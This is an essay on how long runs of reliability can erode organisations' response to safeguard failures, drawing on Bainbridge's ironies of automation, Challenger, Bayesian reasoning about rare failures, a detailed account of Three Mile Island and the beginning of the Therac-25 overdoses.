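# Success-Induced Unpreparedness: How Long Reliability Can Erode the Response When Safeguards Fail

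## The argument that success weakens the response to failure

Success-induced unpreparedness occurs when an organisation loses the ability to respond to a failure because no such failure has happened for a long time. The idea concerns organisations that run dangerous or important systems, such as nuclear plants, makers of radiotherapy machines, space agencies, cloud computing companies and developers of artificial intelligence. These organisations rely on operators, who run or watch the system and must act when it fails. They also rely on safeguards, which are meant to prevent a failure or limit its harm, such as a relief valve, an interlock that keeps a machine from running in an unsafe state, a sealed test environment or a person watching a screen.

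Reliability is how consistently a system does its job, and a reliable system can still be unsafe when it fails. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for resilience, the ability to recover after something goes wrong. It also describes human operators as the part of a system best equipped to help it recover from an unexpected disturbance. If long periods of reliability weaken the operators' ability to do this, a system can become harder to recover even as it becomes more dependable from day to day.

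The argument that this happens consists of five claims, each resting on the one before:

1. The system works well, so failures become rare.
2. Operators and managers come to think failure implausible.
3. Practice, emergency procedures and spare capacity lapse, or nobody builds them in the first place.
4. When a failure comes, people read its signs as something else. Often they explain the fault by a cause outside the trusted system, such as an attacker, a user or another supplier, which is external attribution.
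5. The delay in diagnosis adds to the harm.

These claims are about what happens after a failure has begun. They don't depend on success making failure more likely, so they could hold even for a system whose failures are becoming rarer.

### Origins in process control and the space shuttle

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains much of how automation weakens operators' response to failure in industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Both jobs need skills that the operator has no occasion to use under automation. A practised operator can move a process to a new setting with few actions and little overshoot, but one who has spent years monitoring may set it oscillating. Losing manual skill therefore also makes diagnosis harder,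 because the operator cannot easily tell whether the fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing the oscillation.

Knowledge of the process also fades, because people retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often, and they build it only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She added that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long period. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault, because the controller's corrections hold the readings steady and no trend appears until it can no longer compensate.

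In this account, automation and success are separate causes of lost practice, though they usually occur together. Automation removes operators' routine work, and when it is reliable, they also have few exceptions to handle. Bainbridge noted that operators who face frequent alarms get a good deal of experience in thinking about the process, whether or not it is automated. Staff at a plant that seldom needs them don't get that practice, so she suggested that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". In her five-page paper, she reasoned from earlier studies and did not compare plants with long and short clean records, so the part of her argument about success was a prediction.

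The other early source is about managers and engineers rather than control rooms. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, when a rubber O-ring seal in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Shuttles had flown 24 times before without such a loss. In their paper *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) asked how a run of successes affects the people who decide on the next flight, and compared three theories. In the first, past results don't change the odds for the next launch. In the second, success makes failure more likely because people relax or cut margins that now look excessive. In the third, success makes further success more likely because people learn and improve.

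In Starbuck and Milliken's account, past successes and gradual acclimatisation to risk changed decision-makers' estimates of the odds. Engineers and managers, pursuing partly inconsistent goals, then kept adjusting the system based on what seemed to work. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning and argue that it makes success less likely and continues until something serious breaks.

This supports the claim that success alters beliefs, but fine-tuning does harm by making failures more frequent, whereas unpreparedness makes each failure worse. The *Challenger* accident offers little evidence about unpreparedness in this sense, because the vehicle broke up after 73 seconds, leaving no time for anyone to misdiagnose the fault and be slow to recover.

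### What evidence would bear on each claim

Whether failures were rare depends on what one counts. Before a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, the London Underground had a long history of fires on its wooden escalators. Human Factors 101's *Success, complacency and failure* puts the number at 46 or more between 1956 and 1988. Management regarded fires as inevitable, and the earlier ones had stayed small and burned no passengers. The Underground's record was therefore bad if one counts fires, even though none of the earlier ones had killed anyone. Where small failures were common, the argument's premise that failures were rare does not hold, and tolerance of small failures is the better explanation.

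The best evidence that people came to think failure implausible is what they wrote before it happened, in budgets, forecasts, training plans and safety assessments. Inquiry reports are weaker evidence because investigators write them knowing the outcome, as the Kemeny Commission did after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. One assessment of the space shuttle came before *Columbia*, the second shuttle lost, broke up on re-entry in February 2003. After two serious anomalies during a launch in July 1999, a review team reported in March 2000 on what it called "success-engendered safety optimism" and warned the programme against accepting risk solely because of prior success.

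Business research also supports this argument. *What Happens After Success* (Miller, 1994) argued that companies are especially likely to gather and process less information, and to resist changes in structure and strategy, after a long run of success. But missing a shift in demand is different from mishandling an emergency. The main evidence against the argument would come from high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work with few accidents. Researchers say that these organisations continuously search for possible failures and near misses. If many of them keep doing so through decades without a serious failure, success does not by itself make failure seem implausible.

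*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a process that the organisational scholar Scott Snook named practical drift, the "slow steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedure". People trim their procedures to save effort while little is at stake, and are then ill-prepared when an event suddenly demands close coordination. A researcher would want evidence that this trimming happened during the quiet years, such as changes in training logs, staffing levels or simulator hours. If the procedure never existed, success cannot have eroded it. Confidence may still explain why nobody wrote it, but cost or ignorance may explain that equally well.

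Some regulators require a minimum amount of recent practice, which allows a partial test of whether lack of practice explains slow responses to rare failures. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite the American requirement that a licensed reactor operator work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming. An airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days. If operators who meet such rules still diagnose rare failures slowly, lack of recent practice cannot be the whole explanation. It may still be part of it, because ordinary shifts and landings give little practice in handling rare failures.

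Showing that people misread the signs requires a timeline of what they believed and what their instruments showed at each moment. A good postmortem, a written review of an incident, its causes and the response to it, provides this. *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen* (Roberto, 2008) retells the case of the Mann Gulch wildfire, which killed thirteen firefighters and which the organisational theorist Karl Weick had analysed. The crew took the blaze for a "ten o'clock fire", one they would contain by ten the next morning. Signs of something worse appeared fairly early, but the leader had told the crew to eat and later went off for his own supper, and another man stopped to take photographs. The others took this as confirmation that the fire was minor. The label came from routine, as the argument would predict, but it was not an external attribution, and the case offers no comparison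 with a crew that had just come from a bad fire.

Some evidence also contradicts the claim about outside causes. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and concluded that people tend to blame the technology when automation fails, especially if they had expected too much of it. The tendency is stronger at higher degrees of automation. If people always reacted this way, they would suspect the trusted system first. Timing may explain part of the conflict, since people could blame a machine that has plainly failed without having suspected it while the signs were ambiguous. Settling the matter would require records of people's first guesses about the cause.

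The last claim, that delay adds to the harm, needs an estimate of how much harm a prompt diagnosis would have prevented. The estimate can come from simulator runs or from a similar plant where someone caught the same fault early. Even when diagnosis was slow, the delay may have made almost no difference if most of the damage occurred in the first seconds or no remedy was available.

### Complacency, skill decay and normalisation of deviance

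Three older concepts overlap with this argument, and writers often use them interchangeably.

Complacency means checking a system less than its real risk warrants. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, was a document meant to demonstrate that it was safe to fly, written after about 30 years of operation. According to Human Factors 101, the people responsible assumed from that history that the aircraft was safe, and the work became a paperwork exercise that missed the key dangers before the aircraft XV230 was lost. This was a failure of checking before the accident. Unpreparedness affects the response after a failure, and even a watchful operator can be unprepared if no procedure exists to follow. Some researchers reject the word complacency as a label that investigators attach once they know the outcome.

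Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of use. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths called adenomas. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found an adenoma in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent before. Skill decay could explain the drop, but so could changes in effort or in the mix of patients.

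Gan and Gan's economic model shows how skill can decay without complacency. An organisation in the model pays for two sources of detection, an automated checker and practised staff. The better the checker, the less each extra unit of human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation buys less practice. In their numerical example, the organisation with the most informative checker detects 99.3 percent of errors and keeps no routine practice, while the one with the least informative checker detects 86.8 percent. When the checker first fails, staff catch 21.5 percent of errors in the first organisation and 75.0 percent in the second. Rebuilding starts at once and narrows the gap to 6 percentage points within ten periods, but the errors missed in the meantime are not caught later. The managers in the model foresee all of this and accept it because it costs less. These figures follow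 from chosen assumptions and are not measurements, but they show that practice can lapse (the third claim) even when people do not think failure implausible (the second).

Normalisation of deviance, a concept from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's research on *Challenger*, means coming to accept repeated small violations or warning signs because none has yet led to disaster. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) describes how NASA first accepted one anomaly in the O-rings, then more, until flying with damaged seals was routine. In *System Effects*, she explains why the warnings went unrecognised. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Some were weak, because the circumstances looked so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Others came so often that the machine seemed to be behaving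 as predicted. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the problem posed no threat.

Success-induced unpreparedness can develop without any warnings, unlike normalisation of deviance, so the two need different remedies. An organisation that has come to treat warnings as normal needs to act on information it already has, while one that has had no failures has to gain experience of them artificially.

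*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) restates both ideas together. It lists "false assurance from prior success" as one of four mechanisms that make deviance normal, along with production pressure, organisational structures that block information, and the erosion of independent oversight. It applies this mechanism to AI companies, arguing that each generation of models deployed without catastrophe makes stricter standards for the next one harder to defend. It calls treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety "a logically invalid inference". That is too strong, because a clean record is evidence of safety, though not proof, and statisticians can estimate how strong that evidence is.

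### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on any day, and each day is independent of the others. The chance of n days in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that remains reasonably compatible with such a run, set that chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. It credits the formula to Hanley and restricts it to n above 30. Aronson gives the arithmetic for drug trials in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*. An adverse reaction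 absent from 100 patients may still occur in up to 3 percent, and one absent from 1,000 in up to 0.3 percent.

A thousand days without a failure, nearly three years, are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3 percent a day. That rate would produce about one failure a year on average, and the chance of at least one in the next twelve months would be about two in three. The shuttle's 24 launches are too few for the shortcut, but the exact equation gives an upper limit of about 12 percent per launch. NASA management had put the chance of a fatal accident at 1 in 100,000. The agency would have needed about 300,000 launches without a failure to support that figure from its record alone.

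Using the limit as if it were an estimate of the failure rate causes a separate problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95 percent bounds, chosen to be conservative, may backfire when people use them in later decisions. The paper argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends using all the available information. For a newly fitted valve with 30 successful tests, the formula gives an upper bound of 10 percent on the failure rate, even if thousands of identical valves have worked elsewhere for decades. An engineer who ranked risks by such bounds would spend the maintenance budget on the newest equipment because it had been tested least.

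Two further limits of the calculation matter more for unpreparedness. It assumes that conditions stay the same, but ageing parts, heavier loads and fine-tuning all change them. It also counts only real trials. If pressure never rose high enough to open a relief valve, 1,000 quiet days contain no trials of the valve or of the people who would have to respond if it stuck. A clean record can give an upper bound on how often a system fails, but it provides no evidence about how well anyone would cope. An organisation can get that evidence without waiting for an accident by holding a drill, which rehearses the response to a failure, with or without real disruption. It can also stage a planned outage, switching off a working service to find out who cannot cope without it.

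### Diagnosing a failure that almost never happens

An operator who sees an odd reading has to judge whether a safeguard has failed or something more ordinary is going on. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the reading with what the operator believed beforehand:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of failure, before an operator sees a sign of it, should reflect the base rate, which is how often such failures occur overall. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the sign is if the safeguard has failed than if it has not. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and the sign is ten times likelier under failure, multiplying the two gives new odds of 10 to 1,000, a probability of about 1 percent. An operator who concludes that the safeguard is probably fine has reasoned correctly, and will be right about 99 times in 100. When the safeguard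 has in fact failed, an inquiry will find that the operator dismissed the sign and may call this negligence.

The operator's conclusion should change as signs accumulate, because each further independent sign of the same strength multiplies the odds of failure by ten. The table gives the probability of failure for that operator and for another who starts from odds of 1 to 100,000 after a long quiet period.

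| Independent signs | Starting odds 1 to 1,000 | Starting odds 1 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 91% | 9% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

Both operators update correctly from their starting odds. If the true odds of failure are 1 to 1,000, the more confident operator reaches each level of belief two signs late, a delay of twenty minutes if a new sign appears every ten. An operator who considers failure impossible never comes to believe it has happened, because zero multiplied by any ratio remains zero.

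This arithmetic requires the signs to be independent. Two gauges that draw on the same faulty sensor provide only one sign, and an operator who counts them as two will sound the alarm too readily.

A long quiet period can also make operators more confident in a safeguard while the chance that it has failed rises. This can happen when a safeguard fails silently and nobody finds out until it is needed. Suppose such a safeguard has a 0.01 percent chance of breaking on any day, and nobody has tested it for 1,000 days. The chance that it is already broken has risen to almost 10 percent, while the operators have probably grown more confident in it. A single sign of the strength used above would bring the odds that it is broken to about even.

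External attribution needs one more step in the argument, because both of the explanations the operator is considering involve trouble. If an outside attack seems twenty times more likely than a failed safeguard, and slow responses and error messages are equally common under either, then seeing more of these signs will make the operator more confident that something is wrong, but the attack will still seem twenty times more likely. Only a sign that is more common under one explanation than the other can change that ratio, such as a fault that continues after the operator has cut off the supposed attacker. People who trust the system may not think to look for such a sign.

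However, operators don't have to believe a failure is likely before acting on the possibility. A 1 percent chance of failure justifies a one-hour check if missing the failure would waste a thousand hours, since a hundred such checks would take 100 hours and save 1,000 on average. Operators can also follow symptom-based procedures, which are emergency instructions based on what the instruments show, such as restoring cooling whenever the temperature passes a given limit. These procedures make a mistaken prior less harmful because operators can begin limiting the damage before they know the cause.

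## Three Mile Island, 1979: operators who did not recognise an open valve

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, several pumps stopped at the newer of two reactors on Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A valve opened to relieve the resulting rise in pressure, then failed to close. The operators took more than two hours to shut off the leak, and by then the reactor's core was already being damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission, concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if people had responded correctly. It attributed their failure partly to a belief that nuclear plants were safe, which had grown stronger over years without harm to the public. This explanation is close to the five-step argument about success.

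### A leak that looked like too much water

The reactor heated water that pumps drove round a closed circuit. At a pressure of about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), the water stayed liquid even at several hundred degrees. It passed its heat to a separate supply of water in two steam generators, producing steam that drove the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, a little over half full of water with steam above it, kept the circuit at the right pressure. On top of the tank was a relief valve that opened when the pressure rose too high. If it stuck open, operators could close the block valve on the same outlet.

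The pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. Heat built up in the reactor's cooling circuit, the relief valve opened, and eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. Radioactive material in the core went on producing about 6 percent as much heat as before, so the core still needed water. The pressure then fell, and the relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stayed open. A light on the control panel showed only that the power used to open the valve had gone off, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

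Two minutes in, the falling pressure automatically started two large emergency pumps, which together forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the circuit. The water level in the pressuriser kept rising. Operators used that level to judge how much water the circuit held. Their training had taught them never to let the circuit "go solid", meaning fill completely with water, because they would then struggle to control the pressure. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, the operator Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

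The pressuriser's water level was misleading because the leak was at the top of the tank. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressuriser and out through the leak. The gauge reading therefore rose while the reactor emptied. The operators even began draining water from the circuit to bring the level down. The Kemeny Commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if they had left the emergency pumps alone.

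More signs of a leak appeared over the next two hours.

| Time | What happened | How the crew responded |
|---|---|---|
| First two hours | The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F | Put the heat down to a known leak and to the valve's brief opening |
| 4:11 | An alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building | Did not know where the water came from, and stopped the sump pumps at about 4:39 |
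| 4:20 | Instruments counted more neutrons than normal in the core | Did not connect the count with steam in the core |
| Soon after 5:00 | The four main coolant pumps shook violently | Feared damage to the pumps, and had shut down all four by 5:41 |

The crew had instructions for a hot drain pipe. One procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another required operators to close the block valve at 130°F. But the relief valve or one near it had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, had seen readings of about 198°F, and occasionally just over 200°F, during normal operation. He remembered the temperature during the accident as about 230°F and attributed it to residual heat. This was normalisation of deviance, because the plant had been running with a leak that its own procedure told staff to isolate. As a result, operators could no longer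 use a hot pipe to tell a stuck valve from normal operation. A long period without leaks would have made the same reading more alarming, the opposite of what the argument about success predicts.

The operators finally closed the block valve at 6:22, but it remains unclear who thought of it. Shortly after six, a representative of Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, asked by telephone whether the valve was shut. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but he also testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. They still did not realise how much water the reactor had lost. They did not restore the full emergency flow for almost another hour, and then kept it on for only 18 minutes.

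By about 6:15 the top of the core was out of the water. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the metal casing failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods, and put the cost of the accident at between one and two billion dollars. Since the core stayed covered for well over an hour, a correct diagnosis within that time would probably have prevented nearly all of the damage and expense. The accident is therefore good evidence for the last claim in the argument, that delay adds to the harm. The crew thought the reactor system had too much water when it had too little, but they blamed nobody outside the plant, so this is not a case of external attribution.

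### Belief in safety and the record behind it

The Kemeny Commission wrote that, after many years in which nuclear plants had done no known harm to the public, the belief that they were safe enough "grew into a conviction". It said that one must recognise this to understand why people had not taken steps that could have prevented the accident. Much of its evidence concerned the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the companies that built and ran the plants. One NRC director used the word "mindset" five times in ten minutes of testimony, describing an assumption that an operator's presence could only improve matters. Engineers had studied the sudden break of a huge pipe in great detail. Because people cannot respond fast enough to such a break, the engineers automated the response. They came to assume that a plant able to survive the largest break needed little analysis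 of smaller ones. But small leaks develop slowly, and their control may depend on what the operators do.

Preparations outside the plant were also poor. The Kemeny Commission found almost no detailed emergency plans in the surrounding communities. The authorities had to be able to protect residents only within two miles of the plant, but during the accident the NRC considered evacuating people as far as 20 miles away.

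All this is consistent with success having made failure seem implausible, though that does not explain the preoccupation with large pipe breaks. The designers thought failure was possible, since they planned for a catastrophic break, but they prepared for the wrong failure. They made that choice before the plants had any operating record, so years without public harm could not have caused it, though they could have kept people from questioning it.

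The safety record was also weaker evidence than it looked. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the Kemeny Commission, wrote in a separate statement that American commercial reactors had run for 480 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) with no identifiable effect on the public's physical health. By the rule of three, 480 reactor-years without a harmful accident are compatible with a rate of up to 3/480, or about 0.6 percent a year for each reactor. With 72 reactors operating, the record could not exclude a harmful accident somewhere in the country about every two years. Pigford wrote this seven months after the accident and still counted the record as unbroken, because the plant had contained most of the radiation. The record counted only harm to the public, so it provided little information about how close other plants had come to severe core damage.

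A government-commissioned study of reactor safety in 1974 had found that small leaks were much more likely than the large breaks plants were designed to withstand, and could have the same consequences. The Kemeny Commission noted that, on the study's figures, an accident like the one at Three Mile Island should have been expected within the 400 or more reactor-years that American plants had accumulated by the time it happened. The NRC had not used the study systematically in its design reviews. This supports the idea that officials were convinced the plants were safe, since they had a written reason for doubt and did little with it. It also means that some experts had regarded such a failure as likely all along.

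### The same failure eighteen months earlier

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same supplier as Three Mile Island's. The pressure fell, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and no serious harm followed because the plant was running at only 9 percent power, compared with 97 percent at Three Mile Island when its accident began.

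The parts had therefore been unreliable, but none of these faults had hurt anyone. Relief valves had stuck and leaked, and water had got into an air-controlled valve system at Three Mile Island at least twice before the same fault probably stopped the pumps on 28 March. The reactor had entered commercial service only three months before the accident, so it had no long record to inspire confidence. Any confidence its operators drew from success came from the industry as a whole.

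Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, written some 35 years after the accident, he argues that both crews followed their instructions. Babcock & Wilcox taught operators to control the emergency pumps by the pressuriser level, and would fail a candidate who did otherwise in its certification exam. The rule worked for a leak in the water-filled part of the circuit, but nobody had correctly analysed a leak from the steam at the top of the pressuriser, where the level rises as the reactor empties. All five licensed operators at Davis-Besse went along with cutting the flow, and Derivan counts about a dozen people across the two plants who made or accepted the same mistake.

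Derivan has an obvious interest in this account, but documents support it. In November 1977 a Babcock & Wilcox engineer named Kelly wrote to colleagues about how the Davis-Besse crew had stopped the pumps. Another employee, Walters, replied that the operators had responded correctly given their training, and that he and the training department assumed pressure and pressuriser level would move in the same direction during a leak. Derivan reads the reply as proof that the supplier still misunderstood its own reactor after events at a real plant had shown the error.

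Walters's assumption explains a good deal of what happened in the control room at Three Mile Island. Signs such as a hot pipe and a flooding sump should eventually have convinced even a crew that began by thinking a leak very unlikely, but training had given the operators the wrong likelihood ratio for the water level. If the level always falls during a leak, a rising level is almost conclusive evidence that there is no leak, and it can outweigh many signs of one. An operator with no confidence in the plant's safety would have been misled in the same way.

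The Kemeny Commission also called the operators' training "greatly deficient". It had perhaps been adequate for normal running, but it gave too little attention to serious accidents, and even senior operators did not understand the plant well enough to work out what was happening. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not say that the plant would go on losing coolant until someone closed the block valve. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the trivial ones. Craig Faust, one of the two operators at the controls, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind.

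Derivan accuses the official investigators of leaving out the central fact, that the industry did not understand this kind of leak, because including it would have raised questions about every other reactor of the type. That seems unfair to the Kemeny Commission, which wrote that the NRC, the utility and its suppliers shared the lack of understanding behind the operators' mistakes. Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, a polemic against the NRC, makes a harsher charge, calling the operators scapegoats. It quotes an NRC inspection report that blamed their "mindset" about overfilling the system, and objects that this mindset came from training the NRC had approved. The objection is persuasive. "Mindset" can mean a general faith in nuclear safety or a specific rule learned in a simulator, and the operators' actions in the first ten minutes follow from the rule.

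Faith in safety better explains why nobody had changed the rule. The Kemeny Commission listed three further warnings from more than a year before the accident. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analysed how the water level could rise while the pressure fell and sent his work to Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that if the Davis-Besse event had happened at full power, the core would quite possibly have lost its water. He asked for clear instructions to be sent to operators, but none were. The Commission described a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety problems but did not carry them through to a decision.

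Confidence built on a clean record may have made these warnings seem less urgent. But the engineers who wrote them worked in the same industry, with the same record, and were still worried. Ordinary organisational faults also explain much of the failure to act. According to Derivan, Kelly was writing to people above him, so he asked for their "thoughts" rather than a decision, and he never stated explicitly that the plant had behaved in a way nobody expected. Walters believed the training was correct, so he had no reason to change it.

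The only direct testimony that operators thought such an accident impossible also comes from Derivan, who recalls, decades later, that training had convinced operators of the time that a core could not melt. His own reaction in 1979 is more telling. Three days after the accident, he recognised the stuck valve from diagrams on the television news and could not believe that the crew at Three Mile Island had not known about Davis-Besse. He could identify the failure because he had lived through it once, while Zewe's crew had met nothing like it in the plant or in a simulator.

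### Procedures that start from the symptoms

*Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) explains that before 1979, workers had to diagnose the cause of an accident to know which procedure to follow. Even a correct diagnosis was of limited use if the equipment named in the procedure was not working. Under symptom-based procedures, operators instead protect the core first and then identify the event.

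Suppose, for example, that the coolant is at 580°F and 2,155 psi. Water at that pressure boils at about 645°F, so the coolant is 65 degrees below boiling, a gap engineers call the subcooling margin. A leak at the top of the pressuriser then lowers the pressure to 1,600 psi, where water boils at about 605°F. The margin shrinks to 25 degrees while the pressuriser level rises.

Operators with the older kind of procedure must first identify the type of accident. The falling pressure suggests a leak, but they have learned that a leak also lowers the level, so they decide that the circuit is overfilled and cut the emergency flow, as both crews did. Operators with a symptom-based procedure compare the margin with a required minimum, say 50 degrees. The margin is only 25 degrees, so they keep the emergency pumps running at full flow, whatever the level gauge shows, and then look for the cause. If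 there is no leak, they have risked overfilling the circuit, which is a much smaller problem than an uncovered core.

According to Babcock & Wilcox's *Abnormal Transient Operating Guideline (ATOG)* (1981), the utilities that owned Babcock & Wilcox reactors began writing such guidance in autumn 1979. It concentrated on three symptoms: too small a subcooling margin, too little heat passing to the steam generators, and too much. In March 1981, Babcock & Wilcox drew up instructions that include a section on treating inadequate subcooling margin (Babcock & Wilcox, 1981). Babcock & Wilcox's *Technical Bases* records a later revision stressing that operators should not use pressuriser level as a requirement for reducing the emergency flow. This withdrew the rule that had misled both crews.

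Plants were slow to adopt the new procedures properly. NRC's *Task HF4* records that in December 1982 the regulator required every plant to submit a plan for upgrading its emergency procedures, and that it began auditing the results in 1984. In 1986 it warned the industry that many plants appeared to be developing or applying the procedures badly. In 1988 it told its inspectors to check whether operators could use the procedures, rather than whether plants had kept to their plans, and a team inspection programme covered 28 plants.

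*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a review of the new guidelines, concluded that they could be effective "in theory" but raised the concern that different accidents may share the same symptoms. Falling pressure, for instance, can come from a leak or from steam generators that are removing too much heat. Restoring the margin gives the operators time in either case, but they must still eventually identify the cause.

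### Simulators, advisers and shared warnings

Operators from Three Mile Island had trained on a simulator owned by Babcock & Wilcox. After the accident, utilities acquired simulators that reproduced their own control rooms, and the NRC made simulator tests part of licensing. Operators can therefore practise handling failures they may never meet at work, an investment Bainbridge recommended for highly reliable systems. But a simulator can reproduce only the behaviour its builders understand. Derivan compares the training of his day to a driving simulator in which steering the wrong way on ice brings the car back under control. More practice on such a simulator would have made the mistake more automatic.

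The NRC also required a technical adviser on each shift, someone with engineering training who could stand back from the controls and work out what was happening. Evidence from the two accidents gives little support for this requirement. At Davis-Besse, Devanney notes, two of the five operators present had engineering degrees, and the man who solved the problem had only finished high school. At Three Mile Island, the superintendent of technical support reached the control room at about 4:45. He had never seen a high level combined with low pressure and was baffled too, and the block valve stayed open for another hour and a half. The suggestion to close it may have come from a man on the telephone or a supervisor just starting his shift. If so, not having spent two hours believing the crew's explanation may have helped him more than a degree would have.

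American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in late 1979 so that plants would share warnings. It collects reports of failures, circulates the lessons and sends experienced staff to evaluate how other plants are run. Circulating reports would not have been enough by itself. The company that ran Three Mile Island sued the NRC for $4 billion for failing to pass on the Davis-Besse warning. According to Devanney, the court held that the NRC had done all it had to, because the event had appeared in a routine monthly report sent to every plant. The operators had lacked an explanation of why the event mattered and an instruction to leave the pumps on.

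Evidence that these reforms improved the response is mostly indirect. NRC inspectors checked whether plants had written usable procedures and trained people in them, but did not compare how quickly crews handled the same fault before and after the reforms. No American power reactor has suffered comparable core damage since 1979, but better maintenance and fewer initial faults could also explain that. The accident itself is stronger evidence for symptom-based procedures, since a crew that had followed the margin rule would have kept the pumps running without knowing that the valve was open. The rule requires working gauges and pumps, which operators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan lost in 2011 during a long power failure that nobody had prepared them for.

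## Therac-25, 1985 to 1987: a manufacturer that ruled out its own machine

Operators of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, also had to rely on a misleading reading. The machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and in at least three cases its display showed little or no dose. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), repeatedly told hospitals that the machine could not have caused such injuries. No government held an official inquiry. The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which they pieced together from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

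### The machine and its turntable

The Therac-25 produced a narrow beam of electrons. For shallow tumours it used the electrons directly, and magnets spread the beam across the treatment area to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours it fired the beam at a target that gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. Because the filter absorbed so much of the radiation, X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current. A beam of that strength was dangerous unless the target and filter were in its path.

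A turntable rotated the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. It also had a third position for aiming, with a mirror and a lamp, in which the beam was never supposed to come on. Three microswitches reported the turntable's position to the computer. Accelerators of this kind traditionally had electromechanical interlocks to stop the beam if the turntable was in the wrong position, but AECL had replaced many of them with software checks.

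When the software detected a fault, it either suspended the treatment, which forced the operator to reset the machine, or paused it. After a pause, the operator could resume treatment by pressing the P key, up to five times. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, according to Leveson and Turner. One operator who had unknowingly given an overdose testified that such messages no longer alarmed her. Her training had led her to believe that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

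### Six overdoses and their first explanations

AECL had installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Two of the hospitals that used them had two accidents each.

| Date and place | First explanation | Who offered it | How long it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | The patient's disease or a normal reaction to treatment | Her oncologist, while AECL ruled out a beam fault | The burn was obvious within weeks, but AECL's denial stood for about ten months |
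| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | A faulty microswitch | AECL | About 18 months |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | A heating pad, then "cause unknown" | Hospital staff, while AECL ruled out the machine | Staff soon rejected the pad, but suspected the machine only in early 1987 |
| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | An electric shock | A doctor, then AECL | About two weeks |
| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | An overdose from the machine | The hospital physicist | Correct |
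| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | A hardware fault involving the turntable | AECL | About a week |

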